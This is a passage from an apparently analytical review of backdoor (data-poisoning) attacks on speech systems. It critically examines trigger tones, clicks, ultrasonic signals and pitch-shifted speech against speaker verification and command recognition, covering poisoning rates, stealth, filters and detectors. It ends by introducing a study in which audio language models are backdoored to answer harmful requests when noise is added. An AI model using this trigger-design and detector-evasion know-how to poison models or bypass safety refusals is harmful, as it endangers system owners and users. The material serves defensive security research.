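A success rate of 63.5% then corresponds to a p of about 5%. If instead exactly one tone works for each vulnerable customer, a tone picked at random passes about 3% of the time. If the system locks an account after three failed attempts, the success rate falls from 63.5% to between 10% and 14% under these two assumptions.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker who has no backdoor. If a system wrongly accepts 5% of strangers, at least one of 20 different strangers would get in 64% of the time, again assuming independent attempts. The real figure would be lower because some customers' voices are easier to confuse than others. Zhai and colleagues showed that poisoning gave the tones their effect, since all 20 together passed an unpoisoned network at most 4.0% of the time. But they did not test 20 ordinary voices, so their results do not establish that the tones work better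 than ordinary voices.

The attack's success generally rose with the number of groups, while the equal error rate hardly changed. The rise is hard to interpret because it has two possible causes. Smaller groups contain more similar voices, which should help the attack, but the same rule also gives the attacker one more attempt with each additional group.

Trying every tone also takes time. Guo and colleagues estimate 240 seconds for 40 tones of six seconds each. Kamel and colleagues also criticise the extra work at the time of attack, as do Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*. Zhao and colleagues used an attacker's own voice as the trigger and reached 92.0% on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb. However, their attacker controls the training procedure, and they too count an attack as successful if any of several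 recordings passes.

Guo and colleagues used only one recording, a synthetic voice built from the average of many speakers' vectors. It passed as every test speaker on a poisoned d-vector network, and as 52.2% and 64.1% of them on two unpoisoned networks. An average voice can therefore resemble many speakers' voices closely enough to pass as them even without a backdoor.

Independent confirmation of the original percentages is harder to find. Guo and colleagues present results for the 20-tone attack as their own reproduction, but the figures match those of Zhai and colleagues to the decimal. They also list the VoxCeleb result, 52.0% success with an equal error rate of 13.0%, under LibriSpeech, a different dataset. Zhao and colleagues openly reprint the original numbers.

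### Louder tones work better and are easier to hear

In tests on TIMIT, Zhai and colleagues found that louder tones raised the attack success rate and barely changed the equal error rate. Raising the poisoning rate increased both. An attacker can therefore use a louder tone with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but the tone is easier to hear.

Zhai and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the tones have little energy and the system still works normally for other users, but they report no listening test. Wang and colleagues, who later used the attack to test their detector, say that such triggers are often perceptible, and Guo and colleagues say that people can easily recognise them. Cai and colleagues cite the tones among earlier triggers, many of which they consider audible or easy to filter out. The last three groups make these claims in passing, without listening data.

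The earlier worked example partly supports the critics. Its tone is 45 decibels below the speech peaks, and a careful listener could probably hear it in a pause, most easily in clean recordings such as TIMIT's. Background noise in VoxCeleb would hide some of the tones from a listener and also make them harder for the network to learn, which may be one reason the attack worked less well there.

How audible the tone is during the attack depends on how the attacker presents it. Guo and colleagues describe playing each tone on its own, while Zhao and colleagues describe adding the tones to the attacker's speech. A tone played on its own has no speech to mask it, though there may be nobody listening on an automated telephone system. Hiding the tone matters more in the training data, where somebody may check the recordings.

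Cai and colleagues found that stronger triggers also succeeded more often when the trigger varied the frequency or loudness of the speech instead of adding a sound. In a d-vector network trained to identify speakers from LibriSpeech, widening the range of the loudness variation from 0.7 to 2.0 raised the success rate from 85.65% to 96.78%. Thirty volunteers judged 96.6% of samples with the loudness trigger and 90.6% of those with the frequency trigger to be natural. The volunteers judged only one strength of each trigger, so we cannot tell from their answers how quickly speech starts to sound unnatural as the trigger becomes stronger.

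### Clicks against up to 50 target speakers

Speaker identification is easier to attack than verification because the system picks a name from a fixed list of people in its training data, so an attacker can link the trigger directly to one of those names. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with a filter that delays some frequencies more than others, and the attack's success rate was above 94% for all six combinations of dataset and network.

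Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, targeted up to 50 speakers in the same model. Their triggers were 220-millisecond clicks from pens, keyboards and computer mice, placed at random points in the recordings. The clicks were about as loud as the speech, so listeners could hear them but might take them for background noise.

For each click, the researchers chose 250 speakers, or 100 in the test with 50 targets. They added the click to 20% of those speakers' segments and relabelled those segments with the target's name. This changed 0.85% of the training segments with one target and 16.63% with 50. The model was trained on the 5,994 speakers of VoxCeleb2, and its accuracy on clean audio was at least 91.05%, compared with 92.17% without poisoning.

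Fortier and colleagues measured the effect of loudness by training models with click levels that varied randomly within 3 decibels of the speech, then testing them at fixed levels. The table below gives the average success rates.

| Number of targets | Click 3 dB quieter than speech | Click as loud as speech | Click 3 dB louder than speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.83% | 90.31% | 93.32% |
| 5 | 77.23% | 81.42% | 83.89% |
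| 10 | 66.69% | 70.28% | 72.62% |
| 20 | 69.80% | 74.37% | 77.78% |
| 50 | 59.81% | 68.92% | 69.06% |

The paper calls these levels signal-to-noise ratios, but a higher value appears to mean a louder click, the reverse of the usual definition. One sentence reverses this relationship between value and loudness, which does not fit the researchers' conclusion that louder clicks work better.

Raising the click from the quietest to the loudest setting quadruples its power and adds 6 to 9 percentage points. For a single target, matching the click's loudness in training and attack mattered about as much. A model trained only with clicks as loud as the speech reached 97.49% at that level, compared with 90.31% after training at random levels. None of these tests approaches the 45-decibel difference that Zhai and colleagues used, so they do not show how well a faint click would work.

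Fortier and colleagues also tried using the same click for all 20 targets. The average success rate fell to 5.08%, from 75.40% when each target had its own click, and in 94.71% of the tests the model's output was one of the other 19 targets. The model had learned to associate the click with the 20 targets, but the click didn't indicate which one was intended, so the success rate was close to the 5% expected from choosing among them at random.

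The clicks were much less reliable in verification. Fortier and colleagues matched each of the 20 targets from their identification attack to the most similar voice among 1,211 enrolled speakers in another dataset. Most clicks passed as the matched speaker less than 20% of the time. The researchers then trained a new model with the 20 most similar pairs they could find. Several clicks succeeded more than 90% of the time when the cosine similarity was above 0.8, but others failed despite equally similar voices. Such pairs are rare, since most enrolled speakers had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 to their closest match in the training data.

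Fortier and colleagues add that the grouping method of Zhai and colleagues did not work on VoxCeleb2, though they give no figures. Group size may explain this. Twenty groups of VoxCeleb2 speakers would have about 300 members each, compared with fewer than 30 in the original experiments. Larger groups probably contain more varied voices, which limits how similar one trigger can be to all of them. Keeping the groups at 30 members would take about 200 triggers, and the attacker might have to try them all.

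## A tone above human hearing in spoken-command recognition

Zhai and colleagues had to keep their tones faint because the tones lay within the range of human hearing, but a tone above that range can be strong and still go unnoticed. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor with a tone at 21,000 hertz, to their knowledge the first inaudible trigger tried on speech recognition. By Terhardt's formula, a tone at that frequency would have to reach about 195 decibels to be heard in quiet. That is far louder than any ordinary loudspeaker can play, though the exact figure means little so far outside normal hearing.

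The attacker in this scenario can add a small number of altered recordings to the training set but knows nothing about the model's design or training method.

### Three networks and a 21,000-hertz tone

The researchers used Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of single words. They dropped every file shorter than a second, which left 21,312 recordings in a ten-word set and 58,252 in a 30-word set. After they set aside data for validation and testing, about 13,640 and 37,280 remained for training. They relabelled the altered recordings as "off" in the ten-word set and "on" in the 30-word set.

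Speech Commands recordings have 16,000 samples per second, so they cannot contain a tone above 8,000 hertz. The researchers therefore resampled them all to 44,100 samples per second, which raises the limit to 22,050 hertz, and then added the tone.

The networks did not receive the log-mel spectrogram directly. They received mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which an additional step computes from the levels E of the 40 mel bands in each frame:

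$$c_n = \sum_{k=1}^{40} E_k \cos\left(\frac{\pi n (k - \tfrac{1}{2})}{40}\right)$$

The coefficient c₀ is the sum of all the levels, c₁ compares the low bands with the high ones, and later coefficients describe finer differences. Nearly every coefficient depends on all 40 bands, so a change in one band changes almost all the coefficients.

Two of the networks were convolutional, which means they scan the input with small filters. The third was recurrent, so it reads the frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It also uses an attention layer to weight each moment. The table shows each network's accuracy on clean recordings, first without poisoning and then with the largest number of poisoned recordings used in the main experiments, which was 80 for the convolutional networks and 160 for the recurrent one.

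| Network | Adjustable parameters | Words | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy with most poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 284,778 | 10 | 90.13% | 90.14% |
| | | 30 | 87.58% | 87.47% |
| Large convolutional | 5,975,882 | 10 | 95.71% | 95.85% |
| | | 30 | 95.14% | 93.52% |
| Recurrent | 180,569 | 10 | 91.27% | 90.72% |
| | | 30 | 91.45% | 91.77% |

Most of these differences are too small to reveal a backdoor. The largest is a 1.62-point drop for the large convolutional network with 30 words, but its results also varied a lot (±3.62 points). Eighty false labels among 37,280 could hardly cause such a drop by themselves, so a few unstable training runs are a more likely explanation.

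The tone lasted 20, 40, 60 or 80 milliseconds in one group of tests and 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 milliseconds in another. The researchers placed it at the beginning, middle or end of the one-second recording, or split it into five equal pieces spread over the whole second. They ran each experiment 15 times.

### How many recordings the attacker has to alter

With 200 altered recordings, both convolutional networks responded to the tone almost every time, even when it lasted only 20 milliseconds and sat in the middle of the word. Two hundred recordings is 0.54% of the 30-word training set and 1.5% of the ten-word set. Longer tones reached a high attack success rate with only 20 altered recordings, or 0.05% of the larger set. Zhai and colleagues had used a poisoning rate of 15% and succeeded less often, though against speaker verification, a harder target.

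Koffas and colleagues found no significant difference between the two datasets for any network, even though 80 recordings are almost three times as large a share of the smaller one. This suggests that the number of altered recordings matters more than the poisoning rate. If so, a bigger dataset gives less protection than one might expect from its size. The paper does not propose this rule, and two datasets are not much evidence for it.

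The researchers calculated the attack success rate over the whole test set, including recordings of the target word. A network unaffected by the tone would therefore score roughly 10% with ten words and 3% with 30. This inflates low success rates but makes little difference to those near 100%.

### Long tones, short tones and tones in pieces

The attack success rate rose roughly in line with the tone's length until it approached its maximum. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to the number of frames the tone affects. A 20-millisecond tone overlaps four or five of the roughly 100 frames in a recording, while a one-second tone overlaps all of them.

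The same count helps explain why splitting the tone worked so well. Five 4-millisecond pieces together overlap about 14 frames, more than an unbroken 80-millisecond tone does. Splitting the tone clearly helped in the small convolutional network and the recurrent one. In the large convolutional network it helped only at 20 milliseconds, because slightly longer tones already worked unbroken. With short split tones in less than 0.5% of the training data, the attack success rate could exceed 99%.

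The position of a long tone made little difference, since long tones cover most of the recording. In the small convolutional network, short tones worked worst in the middle, and the researchers conclude that the attack works better when the tone does not overlap with speech. The beginning worked slightly better than the other positions in the large convolutional network, and the end worked best in the recurrent network.

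### Why the recurrent network resisted

The recurrent network responded to the tone less often than the others, even with twice as many altered recordings. Koffas and colleagues looked at the weights its attention layer gave to each moment. After training with 200 altered recordings, the layer still did not pick out a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of a word. They conclude that attention makes the network more robust, and that planting a backdoor in it could be rather difficult unless the attacker chooses the length, position or type of tone well.

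There is a plausible mechanism for this. An attention layer combines the network's responses h at different moments into a weighted average:

$$z = \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1$$

When training corrects an error, the correction to the response at moment t is proportional to that moment's weight a. If the layer gives almost no weight to the few frames with the tone, the network barely learns to respond to them, and training does little to increase their weight because the response isn't useful yet. A long tone or a split one is more likely to reach frames that already have some weight.

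The experiment can't separate this explanation from others, because it includes only one recurrent network and no version of it without attention. That network also had the fewest parameters, and its training stopped earlier, after an average of 83 passes through the 30-word dataset, compared with about 250 for the small convolutional network, so it saw each altered recording fewer times. The number of passes can't be the whole explanation, because the large convolutional network needed only about 103 and was the easiest to attack. Poor word recognition doesn't explain the result either, since the recurrent network recognised clean words better than the small convolutional one.

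### A tone with a band to itself

The conversion to 44,100 samples per second may have made the tone unusually easy to learn. Raising the sampling rate makes room for higher frequencies but does not recover sound the original recording left out, so the converted recordings contain only rounding errors and small conversion flaws between 8,000 and 22,050 hertz. If the 40 mel bands cover the full range evenly in mels, ten of them lie entirely in this nearly empty region, and the tone falls in the highest one.

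In the earlier example, a tone of 20 decibels stood out only in pauses, where it raised the level in its band by 10.4 decibels. Suppose the residue in the empty band is 80 decibels below the speech peaks, at −15 decibels. The same tone then raises the level by 35 decibels, whether or not anybody is speaking. Clean recordings vary so little in this band that the network can detect the change without averaging over frames. Splitting the tone into 4-millisecond pieces loses only 7 of the 35 decibels, because each piece has a fifth of the energy of a 20-millisecond tone. Koffas and colleagues do not report how strong their tone was in the recordings, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

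If speech leaves the band empty, it seems odd that a tone in the middle of a word worked worst. The coefficients offer an explanation. A rise of Δ in the highest band changes coefficient n by

$$\Delta\,(-1)^n \cos\left(\frac{\pi n}{80}\right)$$

The tone adds almost the same amount to each of the first dozen coefficients, with alternating signs. Speech changes these coefficients too, so this fixed pattern is easier to find when the speaker is silent. A network that received the log-mel spectrogram could read the highest band separately. The researchers used only the coefficients as input, but they saw no reason why the attack would fail with another format.

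The empty band above 8,000 hertz probably reduced the number of examples that the convolutional networks needed. It did not guarantee success, since short tones did poorly with only 20 examples and the recurrent network was hard to backdoor throughout. Recordings made at 44,100 samples per second would contain consonants such as "s" above 8,000 hertz and microphone noise at every frequency. Speech has little energy near 21,000 hertz, so a network trained on these recordings could probably still learn the backdoor, but perhaps not from 20 examples. Repeating the experiment on such recordings would settle the question.

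Software can also easily detect an isolated tone. If the clean files in a dataset contain no energy above 8,000 hertz, any file that does has been altered.

### Playing the tone to a phone

Koffas and colleagues also tested the backdoor on a Huawei P9 Lite phone. They modified an example app that recognises ten spoken words so that it computed the same coefficients and ran the small convolutional network. They had trained this network with 80 altered recordings and a one-second tone. The app processed audio in one-second clips and displayed any word the network gave a probability of at least 50%.

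The researchers played the tone from a Lenovo laptop and from inexpensive Philips home-cinema speakers. The phone lay beside the source or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away. At each distance, they tested the tone first in silence and then while somebody spoke the nine non-target words. They repeated each test 15 times. A spectrum app showed that the phone picked up the tone, although nobody in the room could hear it.

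The backdoor worked only when nobody spoke. With the laptop, the success rate was high only when the phone was right beside it. It stayed above 80% up to 1 metre with the home-cinema speakers. Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2022) add in the published version of the paper that the tone still worked at 1.5 metres, but less often. If each repetition was a single attempt, more than 80% means at least 13 successes out of 15, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

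The researchers attribute the failure during speech to the tone's level, which was lower than the voice's at every distance. The tone succeeded more often when the person spoke quietly or further from the phone. A second cause may be that the network had learned from speech with nothing above 8,000 hertz. A phone that records at a high enough rate to capture the tone also captures the upper part of live speech, so during speech the network would receive energy in bands that had always been empty in training.

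When the attack succeeds in silence, the app displays a command nobody gave. This is a smaller threat than turning one spoken command into another, but it could still matter for a device that acts on "off".

Koffas and colleagues expect an attacker with stronger equipment to do better, and research on hidden voice commands partly supports them. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that one team increased the range of its ultrasonic commands from 1.7 to 19.8 metres, and another reached 7.6 metres with an array of speakers. The second team needed an array because a single loudspeaker distorts ultrasound at high power and produces audible sound.

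That problem should be smaller for a single steady tone, whose main distortion products lie at 42,000 hertz and above. However, Koffas and colleagues heard a slight click at the start of altered recordings when the volume was very high. A tone that starts or stops abruptly spreads some of its energy to other frequencies, which may explain the click. They describe the click as hard to hear for anyone not expecting it and call the trigger practically inaudible, but they did not run a listening test.

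### Sampling rates and low-pass filters

A recording needs more than 42,000 samples per second to contain a 21,000-hertz tone. The researchers say that an attacker targeting a system with a lower rate would have to modify the entire training set, which requires much more access than their scenario allows. Their own experiment depended on raising the sampling rate of every recording, which someone who contributes only a few files can't do. The attack is therefore realistic only where the developer already trains on audio sampled at a high rate.

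Few developers of speech models use a sampling rate high enough to capture such a tone. Whisper, Qwen3.5-Omni and HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni all work with 16,000 samples per second. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that this is the preferred rate for speech, but point out that public services from Google and Microsoft accepted higher rates, according to documentation they checked in April 2022. However, a service can accept a file at a higher rate and convert it to a lower one before analysing it, as Whisper does. The tone is a more plausible trigger in music classification, another example in the paper, because music models use higher sampling rates.

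A low-pass filter, which removes everything above a chosen frequency, would also stop the tone. Koffas and colleagues object that a software filter takes computing time and that a hardware filter might remove frequencies that music applications need. These objections are weak for speech, because converting audio to 16,000 samples per second already includes such a filter and leaves the model with less data to process. If software skipped the filter and reduced 48,000 samples per second to 16,000 by keeping every third sample, the 21,000-hertz tone would reach the model as a false tone at 5,000 hertz.

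Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, go further, saying that ultrasonic pulses cannot work in physical attacks because low-pass filters block them. This is an overstatement, since the phone in the earlier experiment recorded the tone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) contrasts added signals with triggers that are properties of the speech itself, such as the sound of a particular room, which input filters do not remove.

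### Ultrasound that enters the speech band

Some ultrasonic attacks avoid the sampling limit by using a flaw in microphones. Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury (2017), in *BackDoor*, showed that sounds around 40,000 hertz, beyond what a microphone can record, can leave a "shadow" at audible frequencies. Despite its title, the paper concerns microphones and not tampered training. The shadow arises because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the air pressure and includes a small part that depends on its square. For two tones with angular frequencies a and b, the square is

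$$(\cos at + \cos bt)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2at + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2bt + \cos(a-b)t + \cos(a+b)t$$

*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) gives the example of tones at 25,000 and 30,000 hertz. The microphone's low-pass filter lets through their difference, 5,000 hertz, and removes the other components. A system that takes 16,000 samples per second then receives a normal 5,000-hertz tone, although people in the room hear nothing. The tone is audible in the recording, so someone who plays it back might notice.

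Koffas and colleagues chose not to use this effect because they wanted to study the risk of high sampling rates. They used a single tone, which stays at 21,000 hertz because there is no second tone to produce a difference frequency.

Li, Ze and colleagues (2023) later used ultrasound to attack speaker recognition at enrolment, when a customer first records a voice. They chose enrolment because most backdoors require access to training data, which is hard to get. Wang and colleagues list *The Silent Manipulator*, a 2023 attack on speech recognisers by Zheng, Li and colleagues, among attacks that use ultrasound as a trigger in physical settings. They also include the 2024 attack of Zhang and colleagues, but its trigger lies between 0 and 8,000 hertz.

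Wang and colleagues also reproduced the ultrasonic trigger of Koffas and colleagues in a speaker-recognition network. The attack succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 20% and lowered accuracy by 0.99 points. The speech came from LibriSpeech, which is recorded at 16,000 samples per second, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how these recordings could carry an ultrasonic tone. Their loudspeaker tests used three other triggers, so they cannot confirm or refute the phone result.

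Zhang and colleagues chose lower frequencies so that ordinary loudspeakers could play the trigger and low-pass filters would not remove it. In one test, three people read command words aloud while a loudspeaker 1 or 2 metres away played the trigger. The attack succeeded 35% to 41% of the time, and 65.5% to 72% of the time when the poisoned training data included simulated room echoes. Unlike the 21,000-hertz tone, this trigger often worked during speech.

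Zhang and colleagues' claim that people can't hear the trigger is weaker. They base it on measurements that put the trigger 3.54 decibels below the room's background noise, and they report no listening test. Because that figure is an overall difference, the trigger could still be stronger than the noise at some frequencies, and it could stand out in a quieter room. A 21,000-hertz tone is above the range of human hearing, so it doesn't need background noise to mask it.

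## A short sound masked by pitch-raised speech

A tone at 21,000 hertz cannot reach a model that takes 16,000 samples per second, so the attacker needs a sound within the range of human hearing and another way to hide it. In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) hid a short, high-pitched sound by raising the pitch of the whole recording and adding the sound at the loudest part, where the speech should mask it.

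*PBSM* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. A later journal paper, *Toward Stealthy Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested it with more datasets and listeners. In every version, the attacker can alter some training recordings but knows nothing about the network.

### Changing the voice and adding the sound

The software computes the spectrum of each short frame and multiplies every frequency by

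$$p = 2^{n/12}$$

where n is the number of semitones. Cai and colleagues chose five semitones, which makes p about 1.33, so a voice at 120 hertz rises to 160. This is the interval between the first two notes of "Amazing Grace". A larger rise makes the backdoor stronger but distorts the speech, and they settled on five after trying out attacks and listening to the results.

Raising the pitch of the speech should make a high-pitched added sound less conspicuous, because the voice around it is also high. It also gives the network a second pattern to learn, which remains if a filter removes the added sound.

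The software then adds the sound to the 100 milliseconds of speech with the most energy, so its position varies between recordings. Cai and colleagues expect this to defeat detectors that look for a common clip, but comparing recordings at every possible offset could still reveal the same sound in many of them.

### Could the speech mask the sound?

The type of masking depends on where the sound is placed, and the preprint gives two different positions. One description places it within the loudest stretch of speech, where the speech can mask frequencies close to its own. The formula places it immediately after that stretch, where it would be masked partly by the loud speech that has just ended, whose effect lasts roughly 100 milliseconds, and partly by whatever speech follows.

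The timing therefore favours masking, whichever description is right, but less so when the loudest stretch comes at the very end of a recording. In that case, the 2022 version puts the sound before the stretch, where masking extends back only about 20 milliseconds. That version also requires the loud stretch to last at least 200 milliseconds to guarantee masking, while the preprint uses 100 without explaining the change.

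The frequency of the sound is a bigger problem for the masking account. Cai and colleagues give neither its frequency nor its level, so the account can only be checked with assumed values. In the earlier example, a 65-decibel speech peak at 1,000 hertz masked a steady 20-decibel tone between about 800 and 1,370 hertz. Raising the pitch by five semitones moves that peak to 1,335 hertz, where it masks the tone between about 1,090 and 1,810 hertz, according to the formula of Qin and colleagues. This shifts the masking in the right direction, but only by a few hundred hertz. If the added sound were at 4,000 hertz, the peak would not mask it. Other parts of the speech near 4,000 hertz might, but the loudest part of a word is usually a vowel, which has most of its energy at lower frequencies.

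The added sound may also be too loud to stay hidden. The 2022 version calls it a "high-amplitude signal", although it notes that a masking sound usually has more power than the sound it hides. The short duration helps, since a 10-millisecond tone must be about 13 decibels stronger than a 200-millisecond tone to be heard in quiet, but that advantage disappears if the sound is loud.

A listener might also hear the sound and take it for part of an already high voice. The raised voice would then camouflage the sound rather than mask it. Cai and colleagues write that the signal "is audibly a sharp pitch". To distinguish masking from camouflage, an experimenter could play listeners the same sound in speech at its original pitch, or at a quieter moment. Neither the 2022 version nor the preprint reports such a test.

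### Attack success on ten and 30 words

For the main experiments, Cai and colleagues used Speech Commands, the set of one-second words from the ultrasonic experiment, at its original 16,000 samples per second. They took 23,726 recordings of ten words and 64,721 recordings of 30 words. The poisoning rate was 1% and the false label was "left". They attacked four networks: LSTM, which is recurrent; ResNet-18, a convolutional design from image recognition; KWT, which relies on attention; and EAT, which is designed to work without a separate preprocessing step. The figures are averages of three runs.

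| Network | Words | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy with poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10 | 93.68% | 93.32% | 92.11% |
| | 30 | 92.62% | 92.56% | 96.21% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.11% | 94.85% | 95.78% |
| | 30 | 95.20% | 94.71% | 96.63% |
| KWT | 10 | 91.35% | 91.27% | 94.39% |
| | 30 | 91.13% | 90.45% | 94.02% |
| EAT | 10 | 93.33% | 93.23% | 90.13% |
| | 30 | 94.51% | 94.01% | 92.51% |

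Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.68 points, which a customer would be unlikely to notice. In the journal version, Cai and colleagues claim success rates above 95% "in most cases" for their methods, but in the preprint this method exceeded 95% in only three of the eight cases above. They also added speaker recognition to the journal version, with 40 people from LibriSpeech and 50 from VoxCeleb1, and report success rates of about 95%. The LibriSpeech set had 2,703 segments, so a poisoning rate of 1% means no more than 27 altered recordings.

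In the preprint, the attack also worked when each word's false label was the next word on the list. This took a poisoning rate of 15%, and the success rate in ResNet-18 ranged from 84.06% to 96.34% depending on the word. A clean-label version, in which the attacker altered only real recordings of "left", had an average success rate of 81% at a poisoning rate of 9%. Since "left" is one of ten words with similar numbers of recordings, 9% of the whole training set would be nearly every recording of "left".

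### How much the added sound contributes

Raising the pitch of speech can plant a backdoor without any added sound. The next table shows the attack success rates for networks trained with different changes to the ten-word recordings.

| Change to the speech | LSTM | ResNet-18 | KWT | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 1 semitone | 5.13% | 33.61% | 38.17% | 37.91% |
| Raised by 3 semitones | 70.61% | 69.70% | 79.08% | 46.17% |
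| Raised by 5 semitones | 80.74% | 85.65% | 82.13% | 73.09% |
| Raised by 7 semitones | 86.09% | 89.35% | 83.19% | 81.61% |
| Raised by 5 semitones, with added sound | 92.11% | 95.78% | 94.39% | 90.13% |

At five semitones, the sound adds between 10 and 17 points, so most of the effect comes from the changed voice. Raising the pitch by two more semitones would add only 1 to 9 points and distort the voice further, so adding the sound is the better way to strengthen the effect.

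The networks must have learned a more specific rule than "a high voice means left". Raising a man's voice from 120 to about 160 hertz still leaves it lower than many women's voices, and a network that output "left" for every voice at 160 hertz would do badly on clean recordings. Multiplying every frequency by 1.33 also raises the resonances of the speaker's mouth and throat, which do not normally rise by a third when someone speaks at a higher pitch. The networks could be detecting this unusual shift in resonance or traces left by the pitch-shifting software, but the experiments do not show which.

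The 2022 version also tested the sound by itself. It worked in a plain convolutional network, but at poisoning rates below 1% it was almost ineffective in a network with an LSTM layer, where raised pitch did better. This fits the earlier finding of Koffas and colleagues that a recurrent network responded poorly to short tones, since raising the pitch changes every speech frame and a short sound affects only a few frames. However, in the preprint a 100-millisecond ultrasonic tone reached 98.61% in an LSTM at a poisoning rate of 1%, so recurrent networks do not always resist a brief trigger.

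### Filtering, retraining, pruning and a loudspeaker

A defender might filter high-pitched sounds out of every input, which would weaken the attack but not stop it. Cai and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by leaving out the sound during the attack but keeping the raised pitch. The success rate in ResNet-18 fell from 95.78% to 65.04% with ten words and from 96.63% to 70.62% with 30.

They also trained the poisoned ResNet-18 further on clean recordings equal to 10% of the clean training data, and the attack success rate stayed above 45%. They describe the attack as largely resistant to this further training, though the training removed up to half of the effect. Pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean recordings, offered little benefit because it lowered clean accuracy by almost as much as the attack success rate.

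The attack was weaker through the air. The researchers played triggered recordings from computer speakers at conversational volume and recorded them with a smartphone half a metre away. The success rate averaged 53% over the four networks. They attribute the drop mostly to the phone, which may have captured the high-pitched sound poorly. The result with the simulated filter suggests this is only part of the explanation, because ResNet-18 still responded to 65.04% of recordings with no added sound. Room echo and the speakers may also have obscured the raised pitch.

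### What the listeners were asked

Only the 2022 test had listeners judge the added sound itself. Cai and colleagues played each of 20 volunteers 20 randomly chosen recordings with the trigger to find out whether the speech was natural and intelligible and whether anyone could identify the added sound. Nineteen volunteers found the recordings natural and intelligible, one found a few of them unintelligible, and nobody perceived the sound.

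That result is encouraging for an attacker, but it is limited evidence that listeners cannot hear the sound. With only 20 people, zero detections is consistent with as many as one listener in seven hearing it. The paper does not report the playback level, the equipment, or whether the volunteers knew what to listen for, and it mentions no untouched recordings for comparison. When Qin and colleagues asked listeners to report background noise, they reported it for 19% of clean clips. Since nobody reported anything in 400 presentations here, the volunteers may not have been listening for faint sounds.

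The 2023 test included untouched speech but asked a broader question. Ten people judged whether recordings sounded natural, with five recordings for each attack.

| Recordings | Judged natural |
|---|---|
| Untouched speech | 100% |
| Raised pitch with added sound | 98% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 100% |
| Three other attacks with audible changes | 0% each |

If all ten people judged all five recordings, 98% means that one of the 50 judgements went against the method. With so few judgements, this small difference from untouched speech could easily be chance, but the true difference could also be larger, and the share of unnatural judgements might be around one in ten. The scores of zero show that listeners did reject obvious distortion. Hearing clearly damaged recordings may also have made the slightly odd raised voices seem more natural.

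For the journal version, Cai and colleagues increased the number of listeners to 30 and again used five recordings for each attack and the same question. They report naturalness near 100%. The larger group makes the estimate more precise, but a listener can hear a short high sound in a recording and still call the recording natural.

### An unheard sound and an unnoticed change of voice

None of these tests measured whether listeners noticed that the voice had changed. A listener who has never heard the speaker cannot tell, since a pitch-raised voice can pass for another person's normal voice. A rating of 100% would then show that the recording resembles natural speech, but not whether it resembles the original.

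Most people could easily tell the original recording from the pitch-raised one if they heard the two side by side, because the difference is five semitones. The journal version of the paper argues that people have a limited ability to distinguish subtle variations in pitch, but this shift is not subtle. The researchers argue more convincingly that people don't rely on pitch to recognise an English word, so they still understand "left" and have little reason to question the recording.

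The difference matters most in the training data. Someone who checks a few unfamiliar recordings may notice neither the sound nor the raised pitch of the voice. But someone who has the original files, or recordings of the same speaker saying other words, could notice the raised pitch immediately, even if the sound were perfectly masked.

The preprint's second method adds no noise but completely replaces the speaker's voice with another person's. The ten listeners still judged all of its samples natural.

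### Later tests of strength and detection

Huang and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 on four networks for spoken commands, including the KWT and EAT designs from the preprint. It succeeded 97.13% to 98.93% of the time with 350 to 450 altered recordings, compared with 93.53% to 95.40% for an ultrasonic trigger. The attack's success rates were higher than in the preprint, possibly because the preprint's ten-word experiments used fewer than 240 altered recordings. Huang and colleagues add that the limited range of usable pitch changes allows only one such backdoor per model.

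They also suggest that a defender could detect the raised pitch with a pitch-estimation program, though they do not test this. A simple limit on pitch would probably miss many altered recordings, because a low voice raised in pitch still falls within the normal range. Comparing each recording with others by the same speaker would be more promising.

Wang and colleagues applied the attack to speaker recognition, with 251 people from LibriSpeech and a poisoning rate of 20%. It succeeded 95.80% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 1.05 percentage points. Of the seven attacks they reproduced, this one had the lowest success rate and the largest loss of accuracy. Pitch helps distinguish speakers, so changing it may interfere more with this task than with recognising words.

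Wang and colleagues' detector, which checks how a model's answers change when the input is disturbed, found most of the triggered recordings, although the journal version calls its methods "nearly undetectable". Given a random pair of triggered and clean recordings, the detector scores the triggered one as more suspicious 97.34% of the time. The changed voice and added sound were still harder for software to detect than a simple tone. The detector's equal error rate, where the rates of missed triggers and false alarms match, was 8.47%, the highest among the seven attacks, compared with 0.51% for the tone. An older detector called STRIP had an error rate of 14.51% on this attack and 0.77% on the tone, while two others did no better than chance on either.

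## Added noise in audio language models

The networks in the earlier experiments picked a word or a speaker from a list, or compared two voices. An audio language model responds to a recording with free-form text, so a backdoor can change how it responds to a whole class of requests. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained such models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary recordings but answer them when the recording contained added noise. They also tested changes in speed, emotion, accent and volume as triggers, and describe their work as the first systematic study of backdoors in audio language models.

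### How the model joins sound and text

Lin and colleagues describe a model that first converts the sound wave x_a into a sequence of tokens, each the number of an entry in a fixed list of sounds. The function φ_a does this step. A second function, φ_e, replaces each token with a vector, and φ_t does the same for the typed prompt x_t. The model then places the two sequences end to end:

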